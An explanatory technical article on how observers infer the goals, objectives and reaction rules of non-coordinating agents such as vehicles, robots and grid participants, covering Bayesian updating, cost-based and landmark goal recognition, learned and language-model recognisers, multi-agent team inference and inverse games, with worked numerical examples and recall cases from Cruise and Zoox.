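# Inferring the Intentions of Non-Coordinating Agents in Power Grids, Vehicle Networks and Robot Teams

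## What it means to infer another agent's intention

Inferring another agent's intention means estimating, from its behaviour, what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next. Automated vehicles need to do this in traffic, robots need to do it in shared workspaces, and electricity system operators need to do it to judge how generators and consumers will respond to a price. Behaviour is the main evidence when the other agent sends no message, or sends one they have no reason to trust, as is often the case.

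A crash in San Francisco on 3 June 2022 shows the problem on a small scale. A driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic while another car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane meant for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the other car would turn right into the Cruise car's path, so it braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other car instead left its lane, went straight and struck the Cruise car near the right rear wheel. McFarland, in *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash*, reported minor injuries to passengers.

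Stopping was a reasonable response if the other car was about to turn right, but the wrong one if it was about to go straight, because it left the Cruise vehicle standing in the junction. The software received no message about which the driver intended, and had seconds at most to respond. The police put most of the blame on the speeding driver, and Cruise counted only one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless turns of this kind. But the recall covered 80 vehicles, and fleets have since grown. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put Waymo's fleet at 4,488 vehicles, a scale at which rare misreadings become regular events.

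### The basic terms

The Cruise vehicle was the *observer*, the agent that infers another's intention and usually has to act on the result. The oncoming car and its driver were a *non-coordinating agent*, one that has no shared plan or trusted communication with the observer.

Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, found that roboticists use "intention" for anything from a strategy to a preference, and they call the notion "complicated and ill defined". A narrower sense goes back to Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 paper "Intention is choice with commitment", which *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) still cites. In this sense, an *intention* is what an agent is committed to bringing about, and its plan for doing so. Commitment makes intentions useful for prediction.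 A driver committed to turning into a cross street will slow down and then steer, but one who would merely like to be on that street might do anything.

A *goal* is a state of the world that an agent is trying to reach, such as being on that cross street. An *objective* is the function an agent maximises or minimises, including how it weighs competing aims. Two drivers with the same goal will drive differently if one cares more about saving a minute and the other about keeping a wide safety margin. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. An agent's *reaction rule* is the part of its policy that determines how it responds to events or to other agents, whether or not it is pursuing a goal. Examples are "brake when the car ahead is less than two seconds away" and a heating controller's rule to switch off when electricity rises above a certain price.

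Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior*, put these ideas into a formal framework. Each agent *i* has a physical state *x*, such as its position and speed, and an internal state *b*, which holds its navigational goals, its traits and its picture of the surroundings. At every time step the agent observes the scene, updates *b*, and draws an action *u* from its policy π:

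u ~ π(b)

The action then changes the physical state *x*. An observer has imperfect access to the physical states and no access to the internal state *b*. Inferring an intention means reasoning backwards from a series of physical states to the internal state that produced them.

### Indifferent, competing and hostile agents

How much an action reveals about an agent's intention depends on how the agent's interests relate to the observer's. An indifferent agent gives the observer's success no weight in its objective, so it has no reason to disguise what it is doing, and its behaviour is fairly reliable evidence. A competing agent wants something the observer also wants, such as the next gap in a line of traffic, and may bluff to get it, though both would lose from a collision. A hostile agent gains from the observer's loss and has good reason to mislead the observer.

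*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between agents whose objectives are identical, overlapping or completely opposed. It places the vast majority of real strategic interactions in the overlapping group, where agents can gain together but still have selfish reasons for conflict.

Most inference methods suit the indifferent case best. Researchers distinguish "keyhole" recognition, in which the observer watches unnoticed, from "intended" recognition, in which, as Kautz explains, the observer can assume that the agent is arranging its activities to make its intentions clear. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey by Albrecht and Stone (2018), found that the vast majority of plan recognition methods are of the keyhole kind and assume that the agent is unaware of the observer. A competitor that has noticed the observer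 breaks that assumption, and a hostile agent may arrange its activities to obscure its intentions.

### Four things an observer may try to infer

An observer may want to know an agent's next action, its goal, its objective or its reaction rule. Each supports different decisions, and evidence that is sufficient to infer one may be far from sufficient to infer another.

Predicting another agent's next action is often enough for a decision about braking. The oldest method is "fictitious play", which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951. A player counts an opponent's past choices, so one who has seen the opponent choose left in seven rounds out of ten expects left with probability 0.7. Forecasts of a vehicle's motion similarly use its positions and speeds. Such forecasts don't need to explain why the agent moves, but they tend to cover only the near future. Hoffman and colleagues found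 that work on human–robot collaboration mostly stops at short-term prediction.

Knowing an agent's goal allows prediction further ahead, but with less precision about the next step. If a robot knows that another is heading for a particular loading bay, it can keep out of the last corridor minutes in advance, whichever way the other goes first. But as Albrecht and Stone point out, a plan often fixes only part of the order of its actions, so knowing the plan may only narrow the next action to a set of possibilities.

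An observer can use an agent's objective to predict its choices in situations the observer has never seen. The usual method is to assume that the agent maximises some unknown function, find a function that its past choices maximise, and then maximise that function to predict new choices. This method depends heavily on the agent being rational. If the agent acted from habit or by mistake, the observer may interpret the habit or mistake as a preference.

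The reaction rule specifies how the agent will respond to the observer's actions, which the other targets can leave open. A car changing lanes needs to predict whether the driver behind will brake, and the driver's destination hardly matters. The rule is difficult to learn because of the amount of data required. If a reaction depends on the last *n* observations, each of which can take *m* values, there are up to *m*ⁿ situations to learn about, or more than a million for ten observations with four values each. Observers therefore use compact models, or match the agent to one of a few predefined candidate policies, called *types*.

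In practice, inferring an agent's intention often overlaps with estimating its traits or predicting its motion. Brown and colleagues reviewed 200 models of driver behaviour and sorted them by whether they estimate intentions, traits or future motion, but many estimate more than one. Hoffman and colleagues describe one system that infers a person's goal and uses it to predict how the body will move, and another that classifies the movement first and infers the goal from that.

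### Bayes' rule

Whatever the target, the observer usually ends up with several hypotheses and has to divide its confidence among them. Its *belief* is the set of probabilities that it assigns to the possible intentions of the other agent. Bayes' rule says how a new observation should change that belief: multiply the probability that each hypothesis had before by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what has just happened, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. For a hypothesis *h* and an observation *o*,

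P(h | o) = P(o | h) × P(h) / Σ P(o | h′) × P(h′)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ on the observer's list.

This example uses invented numbers for a junction like the one in San Francisco. Nine in ten cars in the right-turn lane turn right, so before considering an approaching car's speed, the observer gives "turn" a probability of 0.9 and "straight" 0.1. The car is doing 40 mph. Only 5% of drivers who are about to turn would be going that fast, compared with 60% of those who use the lane to go straight on.

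| Intention | Before | Probability of this speed | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.43 |
| Go straight | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.57 |

One observation has changed the odds from nine to one to nearly even. The observer can then repeat the step with the car's indicator. If it is off, as it is for 30% of turning drivers and 95% of the others, the probability of "straight" rises to 0.81. Multiplying the probabilities in this way is correct only if speed and indicator use are independent among drivers with the same intention, which is doubtful for people who drive carelessly in general.

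The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the middle column. Goal recognition uses some of an agent's actions to infer which of a list of possible goals it is pursuing. It can derive the middle column from how well the actions serve each goal. Other methods fit the column to recorded behaviour.

It is worth keeping the probability of every intention in a belief. Some driver models keep only the likeliest intention, which amounts to giving it a probability of 1. In the example, that would mean planning for a car going straight when it had a 43% chance of turning. Overconfident predictions can contribute to collisions. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes one in Las Vegas in April 2025 between a car and one of the company's empty robotaxis. Zoox traced the fault to cases in which another vehicle creeps out of a driveway and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the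 software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep coming, and could plan a path that left too little time to respond if it stopped.

An observer that updates its belief about a driver's intention step by step can use everything it has seen, but Brown and colleagues note that it may be slow to discount old evidence when the intention changes. An observer that bases each estimate on only the last few moments avoids this delay but is sensitive to noise.

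### Equilibrium, and conflict that nobody intends

An agent often chooses its plan based on what it expects the observer to do, but Bayes' rule as used so far treats the agent's intention as fixed. Game theory describes where such mutual adjustment can stop. An *equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own plan.

Two drivers, A and B, meet on a road with no markings. Each can keep to their own left or right. They pass safely if they make the same choice and collide otherwise. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

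| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both keep left, a driver who alone switches to the right drops from 1 to 0, so "both left" is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, so is "both right". There is even a third, in which each driver tosses a coin and they collide half the time. An observer could know both objectives perfectly and still be unable to say which equilibrium it is in. It has to find that out from behaviour. (Researchers also run the reasoning in reverse, from behaviour to the objectives that would make it an equilibrium, and call this an *inverse game*.)

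Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when agents bring different conventions to the same road. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, following American rules, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian rules. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. The gap arose because the two conventions conflicted, not because GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards.

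Neither driver in the table wants a collision, and much of the conflict between independent machines is also unintended. The machines need the same space, time or capacity, and each plans on a guess about the other. For example, a cable with 10 kilowatts to spare can supply either of two 7-kilowatt car chargers, but not both. If each charger's controller assumes that the other charger is idle, both switch on and overload the cable. If both then back off and try again after the same delay, they overload it again.

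Agents can often avoid having to infer each other's intentions by sending messages. When two agents have identical preferences, neither has any reason to lie, so one can announce its plan and the other can adapt. Messages are less reliable when the agents' interests diverge, and they don't help when an agent must act before it can exchange them.

The other agent's plan depends on its guess about what the observer will do, which depends on its guess about what the observer expects it to do, and so on. Reasoning through more of these steps helps only up to a point. Albrecht and Stone cite an analysis of human play in games that estimated the average depth of such reasoning at 1.5 steps, and experiments in which artificial agents gained no significant benefit from going deeper than two.

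### Where the methods come from

Work on plan recognition began with programs that had to understand people, such as question-answering systems, which give better answers if they can infer the questioner's goal. In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen formalized the problem in logic. They described plans as hierarchies in which complex actions break down into simpler ones, and treated recognition as the search for top-level plans that would account for everything the observer had seen.

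Opponent modelling is older and comes from games. Early chess programs assumed a faultless opponent and chose the move with the best worst-case result. Researchers later saw that a program can do better by accounting for real players' limits than by assuming perfect play. Meanwhile, game theorists worked out how players should reason about rivals of unknown type, starting with John Harsanyi in 1967.

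The phrase "theory of mind" comes from psychology. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) said that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because imputing them helps predict behaviour. They showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as food out of reach or a locked cage. They then offered it photographs, one of which showed a solution, and it consistently chose the right one. Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that the chimpanzee had understood the person's purpose. Psychologists later gave the idea a mathematical form close to the one used in engineering. Chris Baker and colleagues used Bayes' rule to compute probabilities over a person's goals, assuming that people act more or less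 efficiently.

These lines of work had much in common but made little use of one another. *Prediction of intent in robotics and multi-agent systems* (Demiris, 2007) reviewed them across disciplines. In *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*, Freedman and Zilberstein complained that researchers rarely related the methods for one kind of recognition to those for the others. Albrecht and Stone's survey was the fullest attempt to join them, comparing what seven families of methods assume about the agent and its surroundings. Earlier surveys had mostly kept to a single application, such as poker or robot soccer, and cited few of the same works.

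Researchers now use learned models for part of this task. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes neural networks, some modelled on theory of mind, that represent another agent's intentions as vectors of numbers. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which agents built on language models coordinated well based on conditions they could observe, but struggled to reason about their partners' beliefs and intentions.

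## Scoring possible goals against observed actions

A goal recogniser scores how well an agent's actions serve each possible goal. Early systems searched a plan library, a hand-made collection of plans an agent might follow, for the plan that best matched the observations. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a planner, a program that takes a description of the available actions, each with a numerical penalty, and finds a sequence that reaches a given goal with a low total penalty. The observer then needs only a model of the surroundings and a list of possible goals.

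The 2009 method keeps a goal only if some optimal plan for it includes the observed actions, so a single needless step can eliminate the true goal. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner give the example of an agent that crosses a grid to one of six goals by a slightly roundabout path. The 2009 method rules out all six, including the one the agent reaches. Their 2010 method gives each goal a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it.

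### From extra cost to probability

In its simplest form, the calculation has four steps:

1. List the possible goals and give each a prior probability P(g).
2. For each goal g, compute c(g), the cost of the cheapest plan from the agent's starting point.
3. For each goal, compute c(g, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O. The extra cost is c(g, O) − c(g), which is what the agent has wasted if g is its goal.
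4. Convert the extra costs into probabilities and rescale them to add up to one:

P(g | O) ∝ P(g) × exp(−β × extra cost)

The exponential comes from assuming that the probability of an agent following a plan is proportional to exp(−β × cost of the plan). Lower-cost plans are then more likely, but no plan is impossible. β represents how reliably the agent takes efficient actions. Each unit of extra cost multiplies a goal's weight by exp(−β), which is about 0.61 when β is 0.5. If β is 0, extra cost has no effect and the belief stays at the prior. If β is very large, nearly all the probability goes to the goals that imply the least extra cost. The right value also depends on the unit of cost, so a β that suits grid squares will not suit metres.

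Suppose a warehouse robot has taken 4 steps. Loading bay A was 10 steps from its starting point and is now 6 away. Bay B was 8 away and is now 6, and bay C was 7 away and is now 9. With β = 0.5 and equal priors:

| Bay | Cheapest route from start | Cheapest route including the 4 steps | Extra cost | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.71 |
| B | 8 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 2 | 0.368 | 0.26 |
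| C | 7 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 6 | 0.050 | 0.04 |

Bays A and B are now equally far from the robot, so distance alone can't separate them. The difference is that a robot bound for B would have wasted two steps. Other values of β and other priors give different beliefs from the same four steps:

| β | Priors (A, B, C) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | equal | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | equal | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
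| 2 | equal | 0.98 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | below 0.01 |

When the priors are equal, β changes the observer's confidence but never the order of the goals. Unequal priors can change the order. For example, if 70% of robots go to B, then B is the best guess at β = 0.5. If β is too high, the observer treats ordinary detours as strong evidence. With the β in the third row, the observer would be 98% sure of A even if the robot was heading for B and had gone two steps out of its way to avoid a pallet.

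The four steps already taken appear in all three totals, so they cancel out. Subtracting each bay's original distance from its present one gives −4, −2 and 2, which differ by the same amounts as 0, 2 and 6. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), proved that an observer needs only the starting point and current location to rank destinations this way. In an airport with fixed entrances and gates, a security system could compute the rankings for every location in advance and begin tracking people only when they reach a location where a sensitive gate becomes their most likely destination.

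Because of the cancellation, a robot that wandered for forty steps before reaching the same square would produce the same three probabilities, although its wandering suggests that it may not be heading for any of the bays. An agent that wants to mislead the observer can also take a short detour that fits the wrong goal.

### Ramírez and Geffner's cost difference

The 2010 formula uses a different comparison. It sets the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions against the cheapest plan that does not:

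Δ = c(g, O) − c(g, not O)

P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

The observer runs the planner twice for each goal. The planner needs no changes, because the observer adds to the problem a marker that becomes true only when the agent has performed the observed actions in order. One run requires the marker to be true at the end of the plan, and the other requires it to be false.

If the warehouse has another 10-step route to bay A that avoids the observed steps, the cost differences are again 0, 2 and 6. With β = 0.5 and equal priors, the probabilities are 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06. The order is the same, but the probabilities are more evenly spread because the formula gives the observed actions a probability of at most one half when the agent had an equally short alternative.

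Masters and Sardina showed that, in route-finding, Δ differs from the extra cost only when every lowest-cost route to a goal passes through the observations. For example, an agent that can't move diagonally might walk straight up a grid towards three goals, one of them directly ahead. Its path lies on a shortest route to each goal, so all three have an extra cost of 0. But avoiding that path would lengthen only the trip to the goal ahead, from 10 steps to 12. Ramírez and Geffner's formula therefore favours that goal, because the observed path is more likely if the agent is heading there. This case never arose in Masters and Sardina's randomly generated tests, and on maps of connected rooms the extra cost was four to twelve times faster to compute than Δ.

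Neither measure accounts for the number of good routes to a goal. In another of Masters and Sardina's examples, one goal has two shortest routes and another has 3,003. Seeing the agent on one of the two should strongly favour the first goal, but both measures score the goals equally. Ramírez and Geffner accepted this as an approximation, assuming that the best plan for a goal accounts for most of the probability of that goal's plans.

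Their tests also show how much the rankings depend on accurate plan costs. In one task, the observer watches an agent stack lettered blocks and must identify which of 20 words it is spelling, which means solving 40 planning problems. A planner that guarantees the lowest-cost plan took about 20 minutes or more per case, and the true word was always among the top-ranked ones. A faster planner that stops at the first plan it finds took 53 seconds, but with only 10% of the agent's actions observed, the true word was never among the top-ranked ones.

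Most of this work treats a plan as a flat sequence of actions. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) returned to plan hierarchies like those of Kautz and Allen and combined them with probabilities. Their method recognised goals better than the existing recogniser for such hierarchies.

### Whether people infer goals this way

Psychologists call the same idea *inverse planning*. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested it against human judgement in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. In three experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged what the figures were trying to reach. The researchers compared these judgements with the predictions of several Bayesian models. One assumed a single fixed goal, another let the goal change along the way, and a third allowed intermediate goals.

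People's judgements closely matched the predictions of inverse planning, but no single set of assumptions about goals fitted every experiment best. In the first experiment, the model with changeable goals matched people's judgements better than the fixed-goal model. These results are evidence about how people infer goals, and don't establish that the people or machines they watch act efficiently. A β fitted to people's judgements of a figure in a maze may be wrong for predicting a delivery driver's actions.

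Baker and colleagues' method is also more demanding than running a planner twice. Ramírez and Geffner point out that it needs the value of every action in every state for every goal, and a complete record of the agent's actions.

### Landmarks

A cheaper method looks for actions that an agent can't avoid. A *landmark* of a goal is an action that every plan for that goal must include. The observer works out the landmarks once, before it sees anything, and then counts:

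score(g) = landmarks of g observed so far / all landmarks of g

In Craft World, a simulated environment that researchers use for such tests, an agent can build a bridge from iron and wood. To mine a gem, it needs an axe, which it makes from iron and a stick. It makes the stick from wood. Leaving movement aside, the bridge has three landmarks (collect iron, collect wood, build the bridge) and the gem has five (collect iron, collect wood, make a stick, make an axe, mine the gem).

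After the agent has collected iron and wood, the bridge scores 2/3 and the gem 2/5. If the agent then makes a stick, the gem rises only to 3/5, so the bridge still scores higher even though a stick is not needed to build it. The score measures how complete a goal would be, and does not penalise the goal for actions that don't contribute to it.

Landmark counting works well on standard tests. *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (2016) reported higher accuracy than Ramírez and Geffner's approach, which took two to about ten times as long.

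### Recognisers learned from data

Planning and landmark methods both need someone to describe the environment and its possible actions. *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Paster Shainkopf and colleagues, 2024) reviews recognisers that don't need such a description. GRNet, for example, is a neural network trained on past plans that converts a list of actions into probabilities for the goals. GRAQL learns by trial and error in a simulator how an agent would pursue each goal, then selects the goal whose learned behaviour is closest to the observed actions.

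These methods replace expert labour with data, often large amounts of it, and may generalise poorly to situations outside their training. In one comparison in the survey, neural networks were competitive with Ramírez and Geffner's method in only a few domains, and only with a very large training set.

Learning has a clearer advantage when an agent is inefficient in a consistent way. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who may be walking to a grocery to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the grocery take equally long, but the person always chooses the one that starts north, through a park. One day the person sets off east. A recogniser that assumes only efficiency rates both destinations as equally likely, while one that has learned from earlier walks infers the workplace. Lowering β would not help, because the first recogniser would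 still treat every departure from the most efficient plans as noise and those plans as equally attractive.

GRAIL learns a separate policy for each goal from recorded trips. It then compares the actions each policy would take with the agent's actual actions and selects the goal with the smallest average squared difference. Elhadad and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score, which accounts for both missed goals and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. When agents in a small grid world had consistent preferences like the walker's, GRAIL scored nearly 1, while a version of GRAQL scored 0.3 to 0.5. When agents were efficient, GRAIL performed about as well as methods that assume efficiency. But the grid had at most six goals, and the researchers programmed the agents' preferences themselves. GRAIL also needs past trips with known goals, which an observer may not have for a new agent.

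### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model can read the description of a problem and rank the possible goals directly, without a planner or special training. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models the rules of a planning problem, a list of possible goals (about 14 on average), and some of the agent's actions. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the model gave the true goal its highest score, even if other goals tied with it.

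| Recogniser | Accuracy with 10% of actions | With 50% | With all actions | Average number of goals returned at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% | 0.1 |

Much of GPT-OSS's early lead over landmarks came from hedging, since it named almost five goals at a time. GPT-4o did no better after seeing all the actions than after seeing a tenth of them, which suggests that it relied on what goals usually look like and made little use of new evidence. Qwen often returned no answer. The models sometimes gave explanations that contradicted their own scores, and they tended to neglect goals in the middle of the list.

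The results probably understate what language models can do. The models were not told that actions might be missing from the record, and some rejected incomplete sequences as impossible. GPT-OSS generated six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, so the gap between them may reflect the amount of reasoning more than the ability to reason. Models stronger than GPT-5.4 have also been released since. Speed is also an obstacle for an observer that has to react: GPT-5.4 took about 16 seconds per problem and GPT-OSS, on local hardware, often took around two minutes, compared with 2 to 4 seconds for the landmark method.

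### Test data from a single planner

Nearly all such accuracy figures come from two related collections of problems in which a planner generated the behaviour the recogniser observes. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) object in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that these collections don't test whether a recogniser can identify the same goal from different plans. A planner's output depends on details such as the order in which it tries actions, and another agent may reach the same goal differently.

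The landmark method was tested on five generated plans for each goal. In one block-stacking problem, with half the actions hidden, it identified the goal from only one of the five plans. The table shows the method's precision, the share of its selected goals that were correct, under two standards. Under the lenient standard, the method gets credit for a goal if it succeeds on at least one of the five plans. Under the strict standard, it must succeed on all five.

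| Share of actions observed | At least one plan | All five plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 93% |

Some of this gap would appear with any imperfect recogniser, because succeeding five times is harder than succeeding once. The difference was smaller when Abdelwahed and colleagues compared the method's accuracy on the new problems with its accuracy on the older ones. On the older problems, its accuracy was 85% with a tenth of the actions and 95% with half. On the new ones, when it had to succeed on three plans out of five, the figures were 82% and 97%. The older benchmark was therefore a fair guide to typical performance, but it did not show how much success depends on the route an agent takes.

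### Several agents at once

When several agents are moving, the observer may also have to infer which of them are working together. Two drones flying towards neighbouring buildings could be surveying the area together, running separate errands or coordinating an attack. An agent's goal may also be to help or hinder another, and *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to infer such goals. A simpler approach groups agents that appear to be heading for the same places. *Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents* (Zhang, Zeng and Chen, 2021) estimated how likely each agent was to be heading for each landmark (an informative location, such as a waypoint) and clustered agents with similar estimates.

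Considering teams and goals together produces a very large number of hypotheses. In *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning...*, Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026) used a test in which four agents form two pairs, and each pair builds a stack of two to four blocks in its own workspace. The agents can form pairs in three ways, and either pair can have either workspace, which makes six arrangements. With seven blocks to choose from, each pair has 42 + 210 + 840 = 1,092 possible stacks, so there are 6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784 hypotheses at every step.

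The recogniser avoids examining every hypothesis by scoring each team separately. A neural network estimates how likely each agent's action would be if the agent belonged to a given team with a given goal, and the score of a complete hypothesis is the sum of its teams' scores. That leaves 6 × 2 × 1,092 = 13,104 team scores to maintain. For each arrangement, the recogniser adds up the best score available to each team. If that total can't beat the tenth-best hypothesis found so far, it discards the arrangement. This technique, called *branch and bound*, returns the same top answers as an exhaustive search.

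At the last step of a run, the recogniser built 10 complete hypotheses instead of 7.15 million, but it ran only 2.4 to 2.9 times faster overall because most of the remaining work is updating the team scores. It always finished with the right teams and goals. On average, it had the teams right after 1.6 steps but took 6.4 to 7.2 steps to get the goals right too. Runs lasted only 7 to 8.4 steps on average, so there was little left to predict by then.

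The experiment used five runs at each noise level, with complete observations and workspaces that never overlapped. Adding up separate team scores is harder to justify when teams compete for space, because one team's best action may depend on the other team's goal.

### Acting on recognised goals

In *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression* (2023), Dann, Yao and colleagues built an agent for Craft World that recognises another agent's goals while pursuing its own. The other agent may have several goals at once, and training a model for every combination of *n* goals would take 2ⁿ models, or 1,024 for ten goals. Dann and colleagues instead trained one model per goal and kept every goal that fit the observed actions nearly as well as the best one. Recent actions count for more, so the estimates can change when the other agent switches goals. In one run, the other agent picked up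 iron, and the estimates moved sharply against making beds, cloth and rope, none of which require it.

The observing agent then simulates possible futures in which the other agent pursues the recognised goals, and chooses the action that leads to the best results. Its recognition doesn't have to be exact. A wrong goal does no harm if it leads to the same choice as the right one, and two agents that meet briefly may need to predict only a few of each other's actions. (An observer can also act so as to make the other agent reveal its goal, which researchers call active goal recognition, but this one only watches.)

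Dann and colleagues tested the agent in ten scenarios with four kinds of partner, awarding a point for each item made. In some scenarios the agent aimed only to raise its own score, and in others it aimed to help its partner or to beat it. On average it scored 0.79 points more than a similar agent that ignored its partner, and 0.20 points less than one that was given its partner's goals at the start. It outscored the agent that ignored its partner even in a scenario where its list of possible goals didn't include the partner's only goal.

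In three scenarios, it did better than the fully informed agent with three of the four partners. Dann and colleagues suggest that the informed agent knew its partners' goals but predicted less accurately how they would pursue them. It assumed that a partner would plan for all its goals together, whereas some partners behaved more as if they were pursuing one goal at a time.

The recogniser assumes that the other agent doesn't know it is being observed, but two of the four partners also predicted what the observing agent would do. In one adversarial scenario, the observing agent led by an average of 2.88 points against a partner that planned ahead but ignored it, and by 1.82 points against one that knew its goals and could obstruct them.

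## Recovering objectives when every agent reacts to the others

A driver doing 50 mph behind a lorry may want to do 70. If so, an observer that treats 50 mph as the driver's preferred speed will wrongly predict the same speed after the lorry turns off. Most goal recognition methods have the same weakness because they explain an agent's path by that agent's goal alone. An observer trying to recover an agent's objective from its behaviour in a shared space has to work out how much of that behaviour was a response to others.

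### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for an objective that explains an agent's behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that serves a given objective. Control engineers have worked on a version of this problem, called inverse optimal control, since the 1960s.

The observer usually assumes that the agent's cost is a weighted sum of a few known terms. For a car, it might be:

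J = w₁ × distance from goal + w₂ × closeness to obstacles + w₃ × control effort

The observer does not know the weights and looks for values that would give the observed path a lower J than the alternatives. A widely used version from 2008, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, gives each possible path a probability proportional to exp(−J), as goal recognition does for plans.

The basic methods assume a single decision-maker and treat any other agents as part of the surroundings. That is reasonable when a car passes parked vehicles, but not when it merges into traffic, where each driver's best action depends on what the others do.

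### Two robots on one conveyor

Suppose two robots feed a shared conveyor at rates of x₁ and x₂ parts a minute. Robot *i* wants to run at a rate dᵢ, but it also pays a penalty if the total differs from the 5 parts a minute that the conveyor handles best. Each robot minimises

(xᵢ − dᵢ)² + 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 5)²

The observer sees rates of 3 and 4. If it analyzes each robot separately and ignores the shared penalty, these seem to be the robots' preferred rates.

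In an equilibrium, neither robot gains by changing its rate alone, so the derivative of each robot's cost with respect to its own rate must be zero:

2(xᵢ − dᵢ) + (x₁ + x₂ − 5) = 0

Rearranging gives dᵢ = xᵢ + 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 5). The total of 7 parts a minute is 2 above the conveyor's best rate, so each robot's preferred rate is 1 part a minute above its actual rate. The preferred rates are 4 and 5, and each robot runs slower than it prefers because of the other.

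The two readings lead to different predictions. With d₁ = 4, the same equation gives robot 1's reaction rule, x₁ = (13 − x₂)/3. If robot 2 breaks down, robot 1 will speed up to 4.33 parts a minute. An observer that took robot 1's target to be 3 parts a minute would expect no change.

### The inverse game

The conveyor calculation solves a small inverse game by finding the objectives that make the observed rates an equilibrium. Real observations are harder to use because sensors are noisy, may measure a car's position but not its speed, and never show what the driver is about to do.

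*Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for such data that much later work builds on. The first of its three parts is a cost function, with unknown weights θ, for each agent. In the paper's traffic examples, the cost has five terms, which penalise distance from the goal near the end of the trip, closeness to other vehicles, speed, turning and acceleration.

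The second part is the set of equilibrium conditions. As with the conveyor, the derivative of each agent's cost with respect to its own actions must be zero, but now at every time step and subject to how vehicles can move. These *first-order conditions* guarantee only that no agent would benefit from a small change to its own actions. A completely different plan might still be better, so the result is a local equilibrium.

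The third part is a search for the weights whose equilibrium best fits the observations. If y is what the sensors report at each time step, x is the true state of the vehicles, u is their actions and h(x) is what the sensors would report without noise, the problem is to

minimise Σ (y − h(x))² over θ, x and u, such that x and u are an equilibrium for θ

Each squared error is also scaled to reflect how noisy the sensor is. If the noise is normally distributed, the search returns the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, the weights under which the observations would have been most probable. The search estimates the weights and the true motion together, so the assumption of equilibrium helps fill in speeds and actions that the sensors missed.

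The search also needs limits on the weights. If every weight were zero, all behaviour would score the same and any path would be an equilibrium. Doubling all of one agent's weights also doesn't change what it will do. The worked example in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) keeps the weights above a small positive number and makes them add up to one.

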